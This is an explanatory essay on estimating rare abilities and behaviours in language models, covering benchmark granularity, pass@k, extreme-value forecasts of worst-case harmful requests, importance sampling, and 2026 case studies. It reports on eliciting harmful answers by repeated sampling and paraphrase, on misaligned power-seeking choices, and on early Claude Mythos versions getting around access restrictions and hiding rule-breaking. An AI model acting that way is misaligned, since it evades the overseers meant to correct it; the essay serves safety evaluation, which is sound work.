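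The concept scores are harder to interpret than the gaps in coverage. The addition operator was among Llama's worst-performing concepts, but the model isn't necessarily bad at adding. Addition signs may appear in harder questions, a problem that Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. An active concept also doesn't show that the model can use it. Llama handles only text, but it has an active concept for adjusting image contrast, which responds to things like Photoshop scripts.

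The results were fairly robust. Randomly leaving out 20% of the questions changed the scores little, and using a different model's feature dictionary produced similar themes, though not the same individual concepts. But the method cannot find concepts that the model doesn't represent or that the dictionary leaves out. It is best at identifying topics that a model represents internally to some extent but that its tests don't cover.

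### What finer scores cost

Dividing a test into smaller parts makes each part more specific but less reliable. If a 10,000-question test covers 500 skills equally, each skill gets 20 questions. For a model with 50% accuracy, the standard error of each skill score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112

or about 11 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for the full test. When two models have similar accuracy, the difference between their scores on one skill has a standard error of about 16 points. It would need to be about 31 points to stand out from chance in a single comparison.

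But the developer is making 500 comparisons. Even if the two models are equally good at everything, tests at the 5% significance level will flag about 25 skills by chance. If five skills have improved and the tests detect all of them, about 25 of the 30 flagged skills are still false positives.

The Bonferroni correction prevents most false alarms by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 500 skills, a result passes only if it would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Suppose an old model gets none of a skill's 20 questions right and a new one gets 10 right. If the models were equally good, a difference this large would have a probability of about 1 in 2,300 under a standard exact test, so even a jump from 0% to 50% would fail the corrected test.

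Arda and colleagues used this correction when comparing pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions. They found significant differences on 14 of 100 skills, but each result combined 81 pairs of models. A developer with a single new model has much less evidence.

It is more practical to treat the first round of alarms as a list of candidates for retesting. The developer could write 200 new questions for each of the 30 flagged skills and test both models again. This would take 6,000 questions, compared with 100,000 for all 500 skills. At the 5% level, probably only about one of the 25 false alarms would recur in the second test. Retesting only the flagged skills can still miss a skill that the first 20 questions failed to flag.

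Real tests do not cover skills equally. In SkillEval, 36% of the 100 skills had fewer than ten questions. BIG-Bench Hard supplied 5,761 of the 9,523 questions but added only one skill to those already covered by three of the other benchmarks.

A question's format adds more uncertainty. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave models 2,365 school science questions in 32 formats that varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. With one format, the reliability of each question's measured difficulty was at most 0.65, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging over all 32 formats raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance. Format effects can largely cancel out over thousands of questions, but they may not in a set of only 20.

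### Borrowing evidence from other skills

Statistical methods can estimate a skill from fewer questions by also using the AI model's results on other questions. When SkillEval profiles a new model, it starts with the average profile of 3,048 earlier models and the correlations between their skills. Each answer then changes the estimates for both the tested skill and related ones. After 20 well-chosen questions, its predictions of the model's benchmark scores were off by an average of 6.1 percentage points, about the same as after 100 random questions.

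This works well for models with ordinary profiles. For an unusual model, it pulls the estimate towards what earlier models with similar results could do. Suppose those models' results suggest a 10% success rate on some skill, and the system gives that expectation as much weight as 40 answers. If the new model gets 10 out of 20 questions right, the combined estimate is (4 + 10) / 60, or about 23%. The developer would see only a modest strength, even though the model's own answers suggest a 50% success rate.

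The way SkillEval chooses questions adds to the problem. It gives priority to questions that involve several skills and whose outcome is most uncertain, ranking them by

p(1 − p) × number of skills

where p is the predicted chance of a correct answer. A question with a predicted success rate of 1% gets about one twenty-fifth of the priority of an otherwise similar question at 50%. The system is therefore unlikely to test a skill that it expects the model to lack, even though a success there would be the most surprising result.

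### Which rare skills can these methods find?

These methods are most useful for skills that already have some test questions but whose results are hidden in a larger average. If a developer knows which skill matters, a dedicated test is better than dividing a general benchmark into smaller pieces. With 400 questions on that skill, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 2.5 percentage points.

Epoch AI has done something similar for computer security with its Cyber index, which includes many security tests that are not in its general index. A model can improve on those tests without changing its general score. However, Epoch AI calculates an index for a field only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two tests in that field, so a model that still fails nearly every security test has no Cyber index.

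Skills without test questions are harder to score. Cognitive diagnosis cannot estimate them directly, and factor analysis can include them only if they affect existing test scores. A model's internal features can suggest what to test next, but someone still has to notice the important concept among tens of thousands and write suitable questions.

New combinations of familiar skills are also easy to miss. Under the AND rule, a model that has every required skill but cannot combine them appears to have made a careless mistake. SkillEval's questions each involve only 1.5 of its 100 skills on average, so they provide little evidence about combinations of three or more.

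More detailed labels also do not help detect an ability that works only once in thousands of attempts, because a test with one attempt per question will almost always record a failure.

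## How can rare successes be measured and forecast?

A model that fails a task 300 times in a row may still succeed once in every hundred attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

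p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound is about 1% after 300 failures and 0.3% after 1,000. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success.

Even a rate that low can matter for a widely used model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million event happens about 2,500 times a day.

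The bound also applies only to the average success rate across the kinds of requests the tester sampled. Suppose one request in a thousand always succeeds and all the others always fail. A tester who tries 300 random requests once each has a 74% chance of seeing only failures. The 1% bound is correct for the average, but a user who finds a request that works will succeed every time. Testers therefore need to know how success varies both between attempts at the same request and between different requests.

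### Trying the same problem many times

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000.

To estimate pass@k, a tester makes b attempts and counts the successes, s. The standard estimate is the chance that a random group of k of those attempts includes a success:

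1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from b. Two successes in 100 attempts give an estimated pass@10 of 19%. The formula requires at least k attempts, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, so a tester who can afford 100 attempts cannot use it to estimate pass@10,000.

Repeating a request can reveal harmful answers that a single attempt would miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the safety training. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

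| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

Another language model judged the answers, and with this many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge can greatly inflate the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made mistakes less often than that. If its mistakes were spread evenly, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers.

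### Sampling until something works

A test with a fixed number of attempts records zero successes on any problem that is hard enough. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called PassUntil, which instead keeps sampling until the model has succeeded r times. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and gave up on a problem after a large number of attempts, such as 100,000.

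Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models that would score zero on an ordinary test. These rates rose steadily with model size, so here too, too small a test could have made gradual progress look like a sudden jump. From the smaller models, they predicted the largest one's score on a code-writing test to within 0.05%. On some other tasks, success rates accelerated faster than their formula allowed, so the same extrapolation would have been too low.

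Stopping at the first success biases the estimate upward, because a lucky early success produces a very high value. If the true rate is one in 1,000, 1/K averages about 0.7%, seven times too high. Waiting for a second success and using 1/(K − 1) removes this bias, as long as the tester never stops before then. PassUntil is also unsuitable for multiple-choice tests, because a model that knows nothing will soon guess correctly.

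### Why more attempts keep helping

On a whole set of problems, the average of pass@k is called coverage. It is the share of problems that a model can be expected to solve within k attempts. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of coverage often falls as a power law in the number of attempts. Once a model solves most of the problems, this is nearly the same as the share that remain unsolved:

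unsolved share ≈ a × k^−b

With b = 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts would leave a tenth as many problems unsolved.

The power law is puzzling because a model with success rate p on a problem has a (1 − p)^k chance of failing it k times, which falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to differences between problems. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems with success rates well above 1/k, and most of the unsolved ones have rates below about 1/k. If the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the share with rates below 1/k is proportional to k^−b, so the share left unsolved falls roughly as a power law. The researchers also proved, under mild conditions, that such a power law requires the density to have this shape near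 zero.

They checked the explanation on Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems and on leading models facing 159 harmful prompts. The failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average failure rate mostly followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where every prompt got past the safeguards within the allowed number of attempts. It had no tail of very resistant prompts, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

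Coverage curves are therefore risky to extend by drawing a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues point out that a fast-falling term can dominate at first and hide a slower one. Suppose that the unsolved share is

0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2

A line through the values at one and ten attempts predicts that about 0.06% of problems will remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 1.6%, nearly 30 times the prediction.

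Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a distribution of success rates directly to the counts of successes and failures, and use most of their attempts on the hardest problems, which determine the curve at large k. With 10,000 samples in total, this tracked the true curve much better than earlier methods. But no method can distinguish a success rate of one in 10,000 from zero after 100 failures. If some problems are impossible for a model, coverage levels off below 100%, and a short test may not reveal this.

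These calculations also assume that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. An agent that reads an error message and repairs its code can become more likely to succeed with each attempt. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such cases. For a persistent agent, pass@k from independent attempts could seriously underestimate the chance of eventual success.

### Forecasting the worst request

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of requests to forecast how dangerous the worst request in a much larger set would be. For each request, it measures the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. This measure can distinguish a request with a probability of one in 10,000 from one with a probability of one in a billion, even when every sampled answer to both is harmless.

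They then converted each probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value, so extending it never produces a probability above 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, provides the next step. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the share of requests scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), follows an approximately straight line in the upper tail:

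log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and ignore the rest. To forecast the score that one request in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, so the score rises with n. Converting back gives p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose a developer evaluates 1,000 requests. The top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% have one of at least 10^−4. A line through these two points gives the following forecast.

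| One request in | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests raises the score by 0.41, which multiplies −log p by two-thirds. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have produced no successes, yet the worst of 100,000 requests is forecast to succeed about once in 60 attempts. Extending log p in a straight line would instead give a success probability of 1% for the worst request in 10,000 and 100% for the worst in 100,000.

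The forecast is sensitive to the few highest scores. If the top 0.1% had reached 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for one request in 100,000 would have risen from 0.017 to 0.039.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments covered requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. A language model wrote many such requests, and the researchers used evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 of them to make forecasts, which they compared with the actual results for 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. Most experiments used the probability of a model producing one particular harmful text, which the model can calculate in a single pass. This makes tiny probabilities easy to measure, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information.

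The baseline method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, so it extrapolated from typical requests rather than extreme ones. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
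| Chance of at least one success across all requests, from 1,000 evaluated | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated that probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

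An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which seems inconsistent with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. A developer would still want to know whether the largest misses were underestimates.

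Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and counted those that contained a key piece of information in any wording. The average forecast error for the worst request fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because the probabilities were larger. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the highest probability would pass 50%.

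In another experiment, they varied the instructions that set up an AI assistant and measured how often it chose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice scenarios. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The method's advantage was smaller on questions where no instructions in the evaluation set had made the misaligned choice the more likely one. Its error there was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline, and these are the cases where a developer would most need a warning.

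The chance of at least one success can be high even when no single request is especially dangerous. If 500,000 requests each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Forecasting only the highest elicitation probability would miss this risk.

### When deployment contains something new

The straight line can describe only the kinds of requests in the evaluation set. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

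They identified two reasons a forecast can be too low. The tail may curve upwards, so that scores rise faster than a straight line predicts, or the evaluation set may lack a rare kind of request that users do send. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of requests. A sample of 44 usually contains none, while a sample of 891 usually contains at least one. When the sample contains none, all the evaluation scores can fit a straight line that doesn't account for the most dangerous requests. Random noise usually makes forecasts too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues found relatively few underestimates in their more uniform sets of requests.

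Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst behaviour is easier to forecast. They fine-tuned a small model that was supposed to keep a password secret, using the forecast error as the training signal, and reduced the squared error about sixtyfold. A gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The approach needs safeguards because a model can also become more predictable by behaving worse. In a run without the main safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

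Even a small difference between evaluation and deployment can make a forecast badly wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of requests can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, if the deployment is large enough. A developer therefore cannot establish that an evaluation set is representative just by showing that its typical requests resemble those in deployment.

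Rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most effective paraphrase. When they split all the paraphrases randomly into two groups, estimates from one group forecast the worst case in the other well. But this is an easier test than forecasting unfamiliar requests, because a random split puts versions of the same request in both groups.

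### Probabilities too small to sample

Extrapolation avoids the need to observe a rare event. Another approach is to make the event happen more often during testing, then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Suppose that a phrase appears in one ordinary input in a million and always triggers some behaviour. A tester can put the phrase in half of the test inputs, see the behaviour half the time, and give each success a weight of

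0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002

Half of all attempts succeed, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.000002, or one in a million, which is correct. The phrase is difficult to find, though. If the search misses an important way of producing the behaviour, the estimate is usually too low and may be zero.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with one that does not need to find any successes. For three small models and eight kinds of random input, they measured how often a model ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next, getting nearly exact answers by running about 4.3 billion random inputs per case. They then tested each method on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, allowing it only 65,536 runs of the model.

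An alternative, activation extrapolation, uses the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. One version splits the activity just before the output into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part across inputs. This turns 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token. The calculation assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true of real activity.

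Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for activation extrapolation when successes are too hard to find, as with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen code, but estimating the probability of that code is easy because the outputs behave as if they were random.

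*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) continued this work on similarly small models. Its method breaks a rare event into stages. If an event requires passing six thresholds, and one in ten of the cases that reach each threshold pass it, the event's probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The tester only has to estimate probabilities of about one in ten. Parulekar and Liu search through possible patterns of internal activity, so their estimate also depends on how well they model which patterns are realistic.

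The best estimator depended on which mistakes mattered more. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat Wu and Hilton's activation method on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tended to estimate too high. A company deciding whether to release a model might prefer estimates that err in that direction.

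### Rare answers to an ordinary request

Wu and Hilton's random inputs and single-token outputs are far from how people use language models. Several methods from 2026 instead estimate the probability of a rare answer to a fixed request.

Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of a model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely. They sample from this version and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version counts as one-thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. If they had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had only a 5% chance of getting an answer that rare.

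In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by training a copy of the model to produce it, while limiting how far the copy drifts from the original. They tested more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. In one set of tests, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even with training included. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were off by no more than about a factor of 16, on average. The larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the method requires an enormous number of samples.

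*Weighted Ensemble Sampling* does not require an altered model. It pauses partly written answers at several points, sorts them by how promising they look, and makes extra copies of the promising ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look promising, so together they represent 1% of the probability. The method might replace them with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002. If five of the copies succeed, they contribute 0.0001 to the estimate. Poor sorting makes the estimate less precise, but the weights keep it correct on average.

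*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from physics to study how often a small story-writing model produces text that is hard to read. The method repeatedly cuts a text at some point and writes a new ending, accepting or rejecting each change so that the texts gradually become more unusual. It can get stuck near texts it has already found. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

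Dorman and colleagues suggest combining such estimates with the extreme-value forecast. A developer could estimate the elicitation probability of each request in a small evaluation set, then extrapolate to a much larger number of requests. The developer would then not need to use the probability of one fixed text as a stand-in for the probability of success.

Most of this research concerns behaviour that safety training has made rare, which is easier to bring back than an ability at the edge of what a model can do. Researchers know how to make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, but not how to make it more likely to prove a particular unproved theorem. Doing that would mean building a stronger model. For such abilities, methods that look for promising partial answers may be more useful, if someone can recognise real progress.

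### Recognising success

Every estimate also depends on a grader, which may be a program, a person or another model. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in a million answers and the grader wrongly flags one answer in 10,000. The measured rate will be about 100 times too high, and only about 1% of flagged answers will contain the behaviour. Checking the flagged answers by hand can remove these false positives, but it won't find successes that the grader missed.

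Missed successes are a particular problem for new abilities, because a grader that looks for a known solution may reject an unfamiliar one. Angell and colleagues also warn that a capable misaligned system could hide harmful behaviour from its judge. Mathematics and software are easier to grade, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program. Reliably testing a persuasive message or a plan for a laboratory experiment may require people to act on it, which can be slow, expensive or dangerous.

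### One model at one time

All these estimates apply to a fixed model in a fixed setting. If an update, a new tool or more time to reason multiplied every elicitation probability by ten, a request that needed about 46,000 attempts on average would need about 4,600. The line fitted to the old scores cannot predict such a change. Forecasting the next model's abilities is a separate problem. Jones and colleagues propose repeating the measurements during deployment, when developers can use real requests and update the forecast as new ones arrive.

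## Has a consequential capability arrived without showing in average scores?

In 2026, language models gained two consequential abilities, one in attacking software and one in research mathematics. Both can be compared with earlier scores.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, including Kaplan and Amodei, had described the general pattern four years earlier in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They observed that loss improves predictably with scale while specific abilities can appear abruptly. Any one task, they explained, is "a tiny slice" of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the whole changes smoothly. They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Their examples included GPT-3's sudden improvement at three-digit addition.

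They also pointed out that people can ask a language model about anything, so an ability can stay unknown until somebody happens to make the right request. Averaging doesn't cause this problem. But their examples of abrupt gains came from existing tests, and none of those abilities was dangerous. All-or-nothing scoring may also explain part of the jump on addition problems.

A new ability can escape notice in three ways. The relevant results may be averaged with so many others that they barely affect the score. The test may be saturated, with models already scoring close to 100%, or so hard that every model scores zero. Or nobody may have tested the ability.

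### Software exploitation in Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to make it generally available, largely because of its skill at finding security flaws and turning them into working attacks. The company's account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. When the experiment was repeated, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times.

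Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a formal version of this test with 250 attempts. If the 181 successes come from that version, the success rate rose from about 1% or less to 72%.

The successes were less varied than their number suggests, because nearly all of them relied on the same two flaws. The test also left out some of the browser's defences. Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when the testers removed those two flaws, and it could exploit four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

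Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for this ability. They attribute it to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Outsiders cannot check this account, and ordinary programming training probably exercises many of the same skills. If the account is right, the case fits the idea that a dangerous ability can come from combining ordinary ones.

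The table compares the two models on general tests and on security tests. The scores in the first three rows appear in *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on Hugging Face's forum. The result for the simulated network attack comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an assessment by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
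|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.3% | 94.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 67% | 83% |
| Simulated network attack, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated network attack, full completions | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Firefox flaws, working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |

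The general scores did show that Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) reports a median lead of 13.1 points over the best competitor on the tests where the model led. On Anthropic's internal capabilities index, progress leading up to the model was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the trend. The model's index score was very uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it.

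But none of this pointed to exploitation in particular. Gaining 72 points on the Firefox test instead of 13 would raise a plain average of 40 tests by only about 1.5 more points, so someone who saw only the average could not tell whether exploitation had improved more than everything else.

Anthropic also no longer considers Cybench, a security benchmark, informative about the best models. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles that Anthropic used, in all ten attempts at each. Scores on CyberGym, another security benchmark, could still rise, but that benchmark tests whether a model can find a known flaw from a description, which is a different skill from exploiting one.

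In another Anthropic test, models searched for ways to crash open-source programs from about 7,000 starting points. Anthropic graded each crash on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 caused around 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and ten at the highest, where an attacker takes complete control of the program's execution. The total number of crashes a little more than doubled, while the most severe kind went from none to about one in every 700 runs.

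The AI Security Institute's results matter because Anthropic has a commercial interest in its own results. The Institute estimates that its simulated attack on a company network would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, but the average share of steps completed rose only from half to just over two-thirds.

Ten attempts per model is a small sample. Even if the two models had been equally likely to finish, all three successes would have gone to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. A retest in May gives firmer evidence. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which the April version had failed, in 3 of 10. Neither result shows that the model could break into a well-defended network, since the simulations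 had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

So averaging hid this ability in the general scores, and at least one standard security test had become too easy to measure it. But Anthropic had tested for the ability, and Opus 4.6's two successes showed that a public model already had it in a weak and unreliable form. In March, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Its staff had already been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

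### Behaviour that no test covered

The system card also describes a clearer case of behavior that Anthropic's tests had not covered. In tests of how a model tends to behave, every version of Mythos Preview looked safer than Opus 4.6. But during internal use, staff saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In some of them, the model got around access restrictions to finish a task. In fewer than one interaction in 100,000, it broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

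Anthropic did not know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff. The incidents happened during long work sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests did not reproduce well. The company has since added tests, and it reports that the final version behaves much better. These incidents reflect the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so they are not purely a case of hidden capability. But they required technical skill, and a more skilful model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

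### The research mathematics of 2026

In mathematics, benchmark scores suggested that major results were coming, but not which ones or how soon. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, solved 13% of a set of research-level problems that can take experts weeks. When Epoch AI introduced a collection of unsolved problems on its *FrontierMath* page in January 2026, it thought AI would probably soon solve problems no human had.

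In the first results on that collection, the Pro version of GPT-5.4 solved none of the unsolved problems, even though GPT-5.4 had the highest score yet on ordinary FrontierMath questions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That score of zero did not show how close models were to solving one. The first success came later and involved two outside users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* explains that it settled a 2019 conjecture that the people who posed it had repeatedly failed to resolve.

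The contrast was sharper in the autumn. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of AI models on 68 important unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and had to write a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other leading models solved none.

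Epoch AI published those scores on 1 September. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI released a solution that same month to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Eleven weeks after the 3% score, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

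A model can have a low average score and still produce a historic proof, because a breakthrough requires solving only one important problem. When Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more in only some attempts. It never solved the other 63. Even a 3% success rate would produce about 20 solutions across the 652 Erdős problems that were then unsolved, and probably more, since the problems Bloom had picked were difficult.

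The test's conditions also kept scores low. A model had to write its proof in computer-checkable form within the $300 budget, which can be harder than finding the idea. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long, and a later computer-checkable version was 1.2 million lines long.

Mathematics scores also did not identify where the biggest result would come from. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* listed GPT-6 Astra first on both its mathematics index and its general index, where it led by two points. In May, Epoch AI had reported that Claude models tended to do worse in mathematics than their general scores suggested. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from work with Claude, though possibly with a newer model than those Epoch AI had tested.

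Mathematical ability was therefore tested, and averaging was not the main reason it was hidden. Models scored at or near zero on the closest tests, and scores that low are little help in predicting how soon a model will succeed. OpenAI linked groundbreaking mathematics to a pretraining loss of about 0.76 only after the fact.

### When biology scores overstated an ability

Test scores can also suggest that a model has an ability that people then fail to get from it. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), however, no model matched the median expert's 42% on correcting faulty laboratory procedures, though every model beat the human average of 40% on a set of virology questions.

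In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The researchers chose the models for their biology benchmark scores and had access to them without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks, three of which formed the core set.

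Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core set, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not significant. Forecasters had expected a large benefit. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median prediction of 27% for the group with language models, and the median virologist predicted 40%.

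The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But it was large enough to contradict the forecasts. If the true completion rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished, and four or fewer finishing would have been extremely unlikely.

The language models did seem to help with parts of the work. Participants who had them were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. As with the simulated network attack, counting only full completions hid some partial progress.

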